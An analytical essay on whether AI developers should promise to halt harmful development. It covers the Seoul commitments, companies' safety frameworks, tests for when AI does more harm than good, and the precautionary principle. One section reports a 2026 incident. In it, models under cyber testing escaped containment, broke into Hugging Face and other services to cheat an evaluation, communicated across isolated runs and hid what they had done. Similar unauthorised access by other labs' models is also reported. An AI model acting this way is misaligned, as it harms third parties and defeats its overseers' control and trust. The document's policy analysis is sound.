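# Whether AI developers should promise to halt harmful AI development

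## What a promise to halt AI development contains

A commitment to halt is a public promise to stop, or not to begin, some AI work if a stated condition comes about. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes policies on severe risks that several companies building the most capable AI models have published since 2023. Some of those policies contain such promises. They mostly address biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that act beyond human control. The promises differ a good deal in what they require. A halt, in the strict sense, stops work indefinitely, a pause stops it until the developer has met some condition, and pacing only slows it.

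### The stages a promise can stop

A frontier model is a model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers do it in stages. They first collect and clean data. In pre-training, the model acquires broad knowledge from that data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, staff refine the model with chosen examples and with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They alternate this training with tests until the results meet their specification. They also test the model for dangerous abilities. The developer then combines the model with filters, tools and an interface, and deploys the resulting system either internally, for its own staff, or externally, to customers and the public. These stages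 often overlap.

A promise may stop any one of these stages while the others continue. Internal use is the easiest to miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers increasingly use highly capable models for AI research itself, with limited outside oversight. A promise not to release a model would not restrict this use, but a promise not to "deploy" it might. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report on the governance of internal use, found that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include use inside the company.

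An example of a partial stop came from OpenAI in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company reported that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.

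Companies' written policies vary in the same way. According to Bengio and colleagues' summaries, Meta would withhold a model from release at one level of risk and stop developing it only at the next level up. OpenAI would halt further development at its top level, "Critical", until its safeguards meet a matching standard. Amazon promises only not to deploy a model publicly without appropriate mitigations, so by that summary it could keep training and internally using a model that had passed the threshold without breaking its policy.

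### Seven parts

The stage that stops is only one of the things to look for in a commitment to halt. There are seven in all.

1. Whom the promise binds. This may be one developer, a group of signatories or, where a legislature has turned the promise into law, every developer in a country.
2. Which work it covers. The promise may extend to all of a company's frontier models or only to one kind of system or research.
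3. What triggers it. Many promises use a capability threshold, a level of ability (significant help with making a biological weapon, for instance) at which a duty arises. A trigger can also be an estimate of risk.
4. What must stop, at which stage, and until when.
5. Who judges whether the trigger has occurred, and whether work may start again.
6. What releases the promiser. An escape clause might free a developer when a rival goes ahead without equal safeguards. A right to rewrite the promise can have the same effect.
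7. What follows a breach. The consequence may be a fine, bad publicity or nothing.

Most developers' promises are if-then commitments: if a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer will either have specified safeguards in place or pause the work until it does. A developer publishes these commitments together in a policy called a frontier safety framework.

The parts of a promise depend on each other. An exact trigger has little effect if the promiser alone decides whether a model has reached it, as does a large fine if no outsider can detect a breach. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) concentrate on the judge. They ask who inside an organisation can stop the training or deployment of a frontier system, rather than just recommend a delay, and whether that decision would hold if competitors continued. They say an adequate answer must include an identifiable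 person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and a stop that the organisation has used or tested under independent observation, though they would also accept an honest statement that it has done neither. This standard is demanding, and useful for reading a promise that many companies have signed.

### The Seoul commitments, part by part

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The promise to halt is in the fourth numbered paragraph of the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories are to develop and deploy a model further only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below thresholds set in advance. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation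 can keep the risk below those thresholds.

The promise binds only the developers that signed it, however capable other developers' models become. The first 16 signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, along with Zhipu.ai from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. The number later rose to 20, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

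The promise covers work on "frontier AI", which it defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. What counts as frontier AI therefore changes as the field advances. A model that counted in 2024 would fall well outside the definition by the end of 2026, even if it were just as dangerous. On a literal reading, the definition would also exclude a new model slightly behind the leaders.

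The largest gap is in the trigger. The promise applies only if a model poses a severe risk at or above a threshold and no mitigation would bring the risk back down, but the text doesn't set the threshold. Each company was to publish its own in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, taking input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate". The law firm Freshfields, in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, interprets this to mean that each company decides which risks are intolerable. The drafters did add that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they asked for specific examples of intolerable risk.

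By November 2025, eight of the 20 signatories had still not published a framework, so their promise to halt had no stated trigger. The published frameworks were often vague about the trigger. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve of them against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds, but the agreement itself did not set any.

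The promise covers both development and deployment, whereas some companies' own policies cover only release. It defines neither term, so it is unclear whether staff could keep using a finished model internally, whether the company would have to delete a half-trained model or could set it aside, and whether the company could start a successor with the same abilities. The promise also does not specify how long the halt would last, though it implies that work may resume once the risk is back below the threshold.

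The company itself makes the assessment on which further work depends, and it should consider the findings of outside evaluators "as appropriate". It must also explain publicly how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models and its adherence to its framework. The signatories promise to assign internal roles and responsibilities but don't specify any. The later frameworks add little detail. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who makes the final decision or holds a veto, and the companies' median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development.

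The Seoul text makes no exception for competition, so a signatory whose model crosses the threshold has to stop even if every rival carries on. But in the preamble, the signatories say that their approaches to all eight paragraphs, which include the commitment to halt, "may evolve" with the science, provided that they publish the change and their reasons. A company could therefore raise a threshold shortly before its model reached it and stay within the letter of the text, as long as it did so openly. It is fair to ask whether that would count as keeping the promise. The question is a practical one because in February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rolled back its own earlier commitment to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

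The commitments are voluntary and provide for no penalties or inspections, so a company that broke them would face only criticism, and only if somebody noticed. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for regular outside checks because it often remains unclear whether companies adhere to their frameworks. California's law SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, a small sum compared with the cost of building a leading model. Stelling and colleagues note that what constitutes a violation is still legally unclear.

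### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 11 July 2026 an autonomous AI system attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Ten days later OpenAI announced that the attacker was its own models, which it had been testing for offensive cyber ability. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, reported that the models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation. Four other services, which OpenAI did not name, were also victims. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved third party's systems on their own, from start to finish.

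The trouble had begun earlier. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, examined the case in its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It found that between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions, communicated across runs that were meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, by dpa-AFX, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period studied. OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues.

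The panel's announcement of the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson is that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It also raises a graver concern, that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said that three long-predicted conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability. It mainly concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people will keep control of more capable agents.

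Carelessness at one company would explain part of what happened, but probably not all of it, because similar cases occurred elsewhere. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Meta also reported similar behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

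One of the two models that OpenAI first identified was not yet public, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026) noted, so a promise covering only release would not have applied to it. The harm also occurred during testing, which developers rely on to determine whether a model has reached a threshold.

Within weeks, on 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model that it says played no part in the attack, might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. OpenAI's policy had committed it to pause development at that level. On 18 August it announced a partial stop, which Forlini reported was the first time it had paused any aspect of development over safety. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took this as a good sign and argued that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar,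 with no fixed length of delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) added that nothing ensures developers will take that time.

People who think some AI work would do more harm than good propose three different responses. The first is refusal, in which a person or organisation declines to do certain work, whatever others do. The second is caution, in which a developer keeps building, subject to tests and safeguards, and may have to pause. The third is prevention, in which nobody may build a certain kind of system and an authority enforces the rule on those who disagree.

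## When an AI system would do more harm than good

Refusal, caution and prevention all start from a judgement that some AI work would, or at least might, do more harm than good. Four common tests set when that judgement triggers a promise, and the same system can pass one and fail another.

### Four tests

Three of the tests use the same quantities. Let *p* be the probability that a system leads to a catastrophe within a stated period, *D* the damage a catastrophe would do, and *B* the expected benefit of building and using the system.

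The net-benefit test compares expected harm with expected benefit. Expected harm is the probability of each possible harm times its size, summed over all of them. If there is only one kind of catastrophe, the developer halts if *p* × *D* > *B*, where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe, *D* is its size, and *B* is the expected benefit.

The absolute-risk test leaves benefit out. The developer sets a limit *L* in advance and halts if *p* > *L*.

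The marginal-risk test counts only the risk that the system adds. The developer halts if *p*₁ − *p*₀ > *M*, where *p*₁ is the probability of a catastrophe with the system, *p*₀ is the probability without it, and *M* is the largest increase the developer will accept. The baseline *p*₀ usually includes the risk from systems that other companies already offer.

A categorical prohibition needs no probabilities. The developer names a class of systems and halts if the system belongs to it, whatever the benefit.

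Each test ignores something that matters. The net-benefit test permits very large risks. If a catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm and the expected benefit is 6,000, a developer may proceed at a 50% chance of catastrophe. An absolute limit rules that out, but it would also stop a system that added a 0.2% risk while removing a 1% risk from another source. A categorical prohibition can have the same drawback, and it needs a definition that engineers can't easily design around, but it still works when nobody can estimate *p*.

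### An invented example

In an example with invented figures, a system has an expected benefit of 100 units and a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe that would do 10,000 units of harm. Its expected harm is 0.005 × 10,000 = 50 units, half the benefit, so it passes the net-benefit test. It would pass at any chance of catastrophe below 1%. But it fails an absolute limit of 0.1%, because its chance of causing a catastrophe is five times that.

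Now suppose that rivals already offer a similar system. Most people who would misuse the new system could misuse a rival's instead, and most customers could benefit as much elsewhere, so the new system adds only 0.05 percentage points of risk and 2 units of benefit. The added harm is 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5 units, which exceeds the added benefit. A developer willing to accept a risk increase of 0.1 percentage points would still go ahead.

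| Test | No rival systems | Similar rival systems exist |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit, counting only what the system adds | Harm 50, benefit 100: proceed | Harm 5, benefit 2: halt |
| Absolute risk, limit 0.1% | 0.5%: halt | 0.5%: halt |
| Marginal risk, limit 0.1 points | 0.5 points added: halt | 0.05 points added: proceed |
| Categorical prohibition | Depends on the kind of system | Depends on the kind of system |

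When the rivals arrive, the marginal-risk result changes from "halt" to "proceed" and the net-benefit result changes from "proceed" to "halt". A developer that wants to go ahead can hide the second change by subtracting what rivals would do anyway from the harm but not from the benefit. It then compares 5 units of added harm with the full 100 units of benefit, so the benefit appears to be twenty times the harm. But if rivals' products would have done the harm anyway, they would also have provided much of the benefit. A fair marginal test uses the same baseline for both, so the developer halts if (*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *D* > *B*₁ − *B*₀, where *B*₁ and *B*₀ are the benefits that people receive with and without the system. This is the net-benefit test done properly. In this example, the system would have to offer at least 5 units of benefit that rivals do not.

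Rivals' systems may not reduce the risk and the benefit that a new system adds in the same proportion. An attacker who wants help with a weapon needs only one capable system, so a second adds little risk. But if the danger is that a system escapes its developer's control, each new system adds another chance of that happening, regardless of what rivals have built. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It favors using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than where it creates a new one, such as an AI system going rogue. It adds that developers should state the increase as an amount, not as a percentage of the baseline, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

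### How small additions become a large risk

Suppose twenty releases from various companies each add 0.05 percentage points of risk and 2 units of benefit. If the risks are independent, the total chance of catastrophe is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰, or about 1%. That is ten times the absolute limit, although each release adds only half that limit. The expected harm is about 100 units, and the added benefit is 40. Every developer passes the marginal-risk test because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

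Developers use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that some compare a model with human performance, and others with an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model or competitors' models. It warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which industry-wide risk rises undetected. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), most frameworks compare new models with existing AI, and so may treat growing capability for harm as acceptable progress. Baselines that include systems rivals have yet to build are even worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

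A fixed baseline would prevent much of this. Anthropic's current policy has one for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold is a model that could replace scarce specialists whom a weapons team would "otherwise" have to recruit. According to a footnote, "otherwise" refers to a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's release in 2026 doesn't change the comparison.

### The tests in developers' own words

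Anthropic has moved from an absolute test towards one that compares benefits with costs. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels", though that sentence gave no number for "acceptable". Since *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the introduction has set out the aim of making sure that, from the perspective of the world at large, "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, keeps this wording.

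That wording makes net benefit an aim, not a requirement for continuing. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether it believes the benefits justify the risks and, if so, why. The policy does not state that the company must stop if it believes they do not.

The policy also lets Anthropic consider marginal risk when deciding whether to go ahead. If it finds that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and relies partly on a marginal argument to proceed, it must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also analyse "the benefits, if any" of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier. If the marginal argument plays a major role, the Risk Report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors.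 The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk from others' models. These conditions are sensible, but they do not require the added benefit to exceed the added harm.

In February 2026, Anthropic applied the test for the first time and concluded that its development and deployment to date "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It counted only the benefits it adds beyond those of the industry as a whole, which is roughly what a fair marginal test requires. It listed cheaper access for nonprofits, tools for biologists, safety methods that other developers can copy, and advice to policymakers. It judged the risk from each main threat to be low, with the large caveat that its models may speed up other developers, who may not have comparable safeguards. Those developers can train on its models' outputs, infer its methods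 or attract investment because of its success. Anthropic wrote that it is not obvious whether such acceleration makes the world safer or more dangerous.

The comparison of benefits and harms therefore left out the largest indirect effect and had no numbers on either side. Another problem is that most of the benefits come from Anthropic's position as a leading company, not from any particular model. A company that promises to halt has to decide whether the next system is worth its risks. The argument that it does good by staying at the frontier would support almost any model it needed to stay there.

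Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* used a very strong marginal test, defining its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of a list of threat scenarios. If "uniquely" means compared with other AI systems, only the first system with a given ability can meet a threshold. In the invented example, the new system would pass once rivals offered the same help, even if the chance of catastrophe were much higher than 0.5%.

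Meta replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2* on 8 April 2026, the day it published *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The new framework's general condition is that a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. This is stricter than "uniquely enable", because two companies' models can both contribute substantially to the same attack. "Uniquely enable" remains in only one part of the highest threshold, called critical, which covers models whose deployment would carry a risk that Meta cannot mitigate. Several of the cyberattack scenarios also now use a fixed baseline, which is the cost or time an attack would take without frontier AI.

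Meta's promise to stop development at the critical level has become vaguer. The table of thresholds now allows development at that level to continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which is an absolute test but has no stated limit. A later passage in the same document is stricter, requiring safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

Categorical terms are harder to find in these two policies. Anthropic has red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists them in *Anthropic Risk Report* among the benefits the company claimed for itself in August. But these red lines restrict how customers may use a model, and Anthropic can follow them while building whatever it likes.

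### Nobody knows the probabilities

Every test except the categorical one needs a value for *p*, and estimates of it vary widely. Mowshowitz describes how Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report estimated the danger of novel biological weapons. The report put the chance that a well-resourced group would attempt such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody would then use the weapon or release it by accident at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall estimates the report cites range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is about the combined risk from ten such groups.

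That is a 400-fold range. In the invented example, the expected harm could be anywhere from half a unit to 200 units, against a benefit of 100, so the range doesn't settle whether the system would do more harm than good. Averaging doesn't settle it either. The ordinary average of the two ends is a probability of about 1%, which makes the harm and benefit almost equal, while the geometric mean is 0.1%, which makes the benefit ten times the harm. The ordinary average is the correct one for calculating expected harm, and it depends almost entirely on the pessimistic end. Mowshowitz thinks even that end is suspiciously low, because the three-step model behind it could itself be wrong.

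More testing hasn't reduced the uncertainty as much as one might hope. Anthropic was less confident in its August report's assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, than in the assessments in its earlier reports. The company's most concrete tests no longer register improvements in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

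Estimates also assume that safeguards work as described. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one stream of traffic went unfiltered for eleven months. Mowshowitz adds that the traffic involved about 50,000 people, and that Anthropic was most worried about the likelihood of similar mistakes it had not found.

One reply is that other industries set numerical limits on accidents that are too rare to measure by counting. US and European aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which their guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of them came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or about one in ten million flight hours. Regulators assumed that each aircraft had about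 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so they limited each one to a hundredth of that rate to keep the combined risk within it.

Nuclear regulation combines an absolute limit with a marginal one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity. The United States has more than 90 reactors running, so the first benchmark would allow roughly one damaged core a century. When an operator proposes a change to a plant, the Commission's guidance does not normally allow the change to increase the risk of core damage by more than 1 in 100,000 per year. An increase between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100,000 is acceptable only if the plant's total risk stays below 1 in 10,000, and the operator must track the cumulative effect of its changes. The example of the twenty releases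 lacked a rule like this. No organization adds up the risk from every company's AI models, so nobody could apply the rule to the industry today.

The comparison with nuclear engineering is limited because engineers can test a valve thousands of times, and the valve doesn't behave differently under test. Anthropic's calculation for biological weapons multiplies a chain of probabilities, as a nuclear engineer's does, but it relies on judgements where the engineer has at least some measured failure rates. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes Bayesian networks, which link the steps of an attack and revise each probability as evidence arrives. This would make the guesses easier to inspect and correct, though they would still be guesses for some time.

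Even so, a limit can be useful when nobody can measure it precisely. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company that states no risk tolerance still implies one through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily examine it. A published number at least lets them see when the company relaxes it. A developer can also treat its own ignorance as a warning. Meta's current framework includes in its critical threshold new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity the company "cannot adequately characterize or bound with current methods". Whether a system should fail whenever its developer can't show that it is safe depends on who has the burden of proof.

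### Those who bear the risk and those who gain

Adding up benefits and harms leaves out who receives them. Suppose that 20 of the 100 units of benefit in the invented example go to the developer as profit, and that the company is worth 500 units. A catastrophe would do 10,000 units of harm to the world, but shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. The system is therefore worthwhile for them until the chance of catastrophe reaches 20 ÷ 500, or 4%, while for the world it stops being worthwhile at 1%. If the chance is between 1% and 4%, a developer that looked only at its own interest would build a system that does more harm than good, even if it estimated everything correctly.

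The real figures are similarly lopsided. Anthropic's August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars or more in expected damage. Almost all of that damage would fall on people who own no part of an AI company. Many would never have used its products, and none would have agreed to the risk.

Defenders of development can correctly answer that ordinary technologies such as cars also endanger bystanders, and that a cure for a disease would reach far more people than the company's customers. The objection is much weaker if the benefits spread as widely as the risks, but that has to be shown for a particular system, and widespread benefits still don't amount to consent. Compensation is the usual remedy when one party's gain injures another, but it can do little after a catastrophe whose damage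 far exceeds what the company can pay.

Safety regulators have dealt with part of this problem by capping the risk to each person, whatever the total gain. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in guidance that grew out of its work on nuclear power stations, treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most that workers should ordinarily bear. The limit is 1 in 10,000 for members of the public when someone else imposes the risk on them. Below those limits, operators must still reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. HSE is stricter about accidents that kill many people at once, and suggests keeping the yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more below 1 in 5,000.

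The 0.1% limit in the example is lax by these standards. If it were a yearly chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone, a single system would expose each member of the public to ten times the risk the British limit allows. A developer could reply that nobody has agreed to apply factory limits to AI, and that a society might accept more risk for a much larger gain. It might, but that choice would belong to the society rather than the developer.

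### The developer as judge in its own case

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans to develop or deploy. Both work for a company that stands to lose a great deal from a halt. When the August report concluded that the company's work still passed a cost-benefit test, Mowshowitz responded that Anthropic would think so and obviously could not be objective.

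Some evidence suggests this matters in practice. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on AI systems that automate research in Anthropic's February report. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low, and that the analysis had significant problems with rigour. The conclusion may still be correct, but a company that had to convince somebody else before going ahead would have had to repair the argument first.

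The marginal test is the most exposed to this problem, because the developer has to judge its rivals as well as itself, usually with little information about their models. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that a company whose promise to pause has an exception for competition has an incentive to argue that it adds little risk even when it adds a lot. A net-benefit test also requires an estimate of the benefits, which a company that sells the product has a reason to overstate. Under an absolute limit, the developer has only one estimate to skew. A categorical prohibition lets it dispute only whether a system falls within the definition, which outsiders may be able to check.

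In developers' defence, they know their models better than anyone else, and an outsider without access would probably make worse estimates. METR could criticise the February report in detail partly because Anthropic had published it and shared further material in confidence. But this is a reason to give outsiders access rather than to leave the decision with the company. Anthropic's policy guarantees a full outside review only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request one, but had not done so for the August report, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

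## How refusal, caution and prevention differ

Two people can agree that an AI system fails a test and still disagree about what to do next. One might refuse to work on it, while the other keeps building it more slowly or campaigns for a law against it. Refusal, caution and prevention differ in whose conduct they limit, whether the work continues by default, and who has to prove what.

| Question | Refusal | Caution | Prevention |
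|---|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does it limit? | The refuser's own | The developer's own, in how it builds | Everybody's, as far as the authority's power reaches |
| Does the work go on by default? | Not in the refuser's hands, though others may continue | Yes, until a test result or a missing safeguard stops it | No |
| Who must prove what? | Nobody has to prove anything to anyone else | Usually tests must first show a danger, and then the developer must show that its safeguards are adequate | Would-be builders must show an authority that the system is safe enough, or no proof will do |

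Refusal is the easiest to carry out. A laboratory that thinks autonomous weapons are wrong can decline to build them without showing that they would hurt anyone. Prevention is the hardest, because it also restricts developers who have studied the same evidence and concluded the system is safe.

A law can also make caution compulsory, for example by requiring every developer to test its models and admit inspectors. Such a law would bind people who disagree, as prevention does, but development would still continue by default. Licensing could amount to compulsory caution if the regulator grants most applications, or to prevention if it grants almost none.

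### Amodei's definition of pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, is a clear case of caution. Dario Amodei called for slower progress but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to safeguard their models and align them (get them to act as people intend), and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. This differs from prevention because training continues by default.

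Amodei gave two reasons for the change of pace. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their more capable successors. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones available then. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

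His plan has three steps. First, developers would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for rivals. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. The last two steps would restrict other companies too, so they amount to compulsory caution.

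The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, uses "pacing" differently in *How to pace the US frontier*, to mean moderating when AI systems above a set level of capability are developed in a given jurisdiction. A company that finished its safety work quickly could satisfy Amodei's definition without delaying anything, but it would not have paced under the AI Futures Project's definition.

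Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It also says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This is a commitment to halt, but it takes effect only if Anthropic changes its mind. When a developer decides what is safe enough, caution can't protect anyone from that developer's errors of judgement. Embedded evaluators would help with part of this problem. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants them to check in detail whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. But a company could follow all of those practices and still have safety standards that are too low.

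### The precautionary principle

An old question in environmental law is whether work should stop when nobody can show that it is safe. Regulators often ignored early warnings about substances such as asbestos because scientists had not yet proved that they caused disease. By the time scientists had proof, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The precautionary principle is a family of rules meant to avoid that mistake.

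The philosopher Neil Manson found that every version of the precautionary principle has three parts: a damage condition, a knowledge condition and a remedy. If an activity threatens a certain kind of damage, and the evidence for the threat reaches a certain standard, a certain step should be taken. A commitment to halt has the same form, with catastrophe as the damage, the trigger as the knowledge condition and the halt as the remedy.

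The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Its damage condition is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Its knowledge condition is low, since the evidence may fall short of full scientific certainty. The remedy is "cost-effective measures", which governments may not postpone merely because certainty is lacking. Governments may still decline to act for other reasons, such as cost.

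The strong version of the precautionary principle came from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, published in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. It calls for precautionary measures even if some links between cause and effect remain unproved. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity rather than on the public.

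Neither version specifies what the precaution must be, so the principle can support either caution or prevention. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) lists four versions drawn from Richard Stewart. The first is only that uncertainty should not rule out regulation. The second keeps an activity some margin below the level at which harm appears. The third requires the best available technology unless the activity's supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk. These three let the activity continue, while the fourth prohibits it until its supporters have shown that the risk is negligible.

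#### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein accepts the weak form. People buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down, and he thinks governments should reason the same way. He rejects the strong form because it gives no guidance. Every option creates some risk, including doing nothing, so the principle ends up "forbidding regulation, inaction, and every step in between". He argues that it seems to give an answer only because people look at some risks and overlook others. For instance, they feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain of the same size.

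This objection applies to a halt to AI development. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a long halt threatens human health too. The Wingspread wording would then require its proponents to prove that the halt is harmless, which they can't do.

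Daniel Steel's version of the principle rules out this kind of deadlock by accepting a precaution only if the same version does not also recommend against it, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains. A rule that halted AI whenever catastrophe was conceivable would fail this test, because a halt could also conceivably lead to catastrophe. Its supporters would have to raise the standard of evidence until only one side's case met it.

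#### Gardiner's reply

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner answered this type of objection in 2006 by limiting the principle to catastrophes and changing how it works. Under his version, people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule philosophers call maximin. This rule always permits at least one option.

Used everywhere, maximin would be absurdly timid. The encyclopedia gives the example of one option worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another worth 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first to avoid a possible loss of one unit, even if the chance of that loss is only 1%. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

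1. Nobody can estimate the probabilities, or the estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The options that the rule rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

In the earlier invented example, if not building the system leaves everyone at zero, maximin recommends a halt however unlikely the catastrophe is. A real system might well meet the first condition, because Anthropic's estimates for a single biological threat varied by a factor of 400. Human extinction would certainly meet the third. People disagree about the fourth, and Hopster (2021) notes that several philosophers insist on a plausibility threshold like this so that nobody has to take precautions against every imaginable catastrophe.

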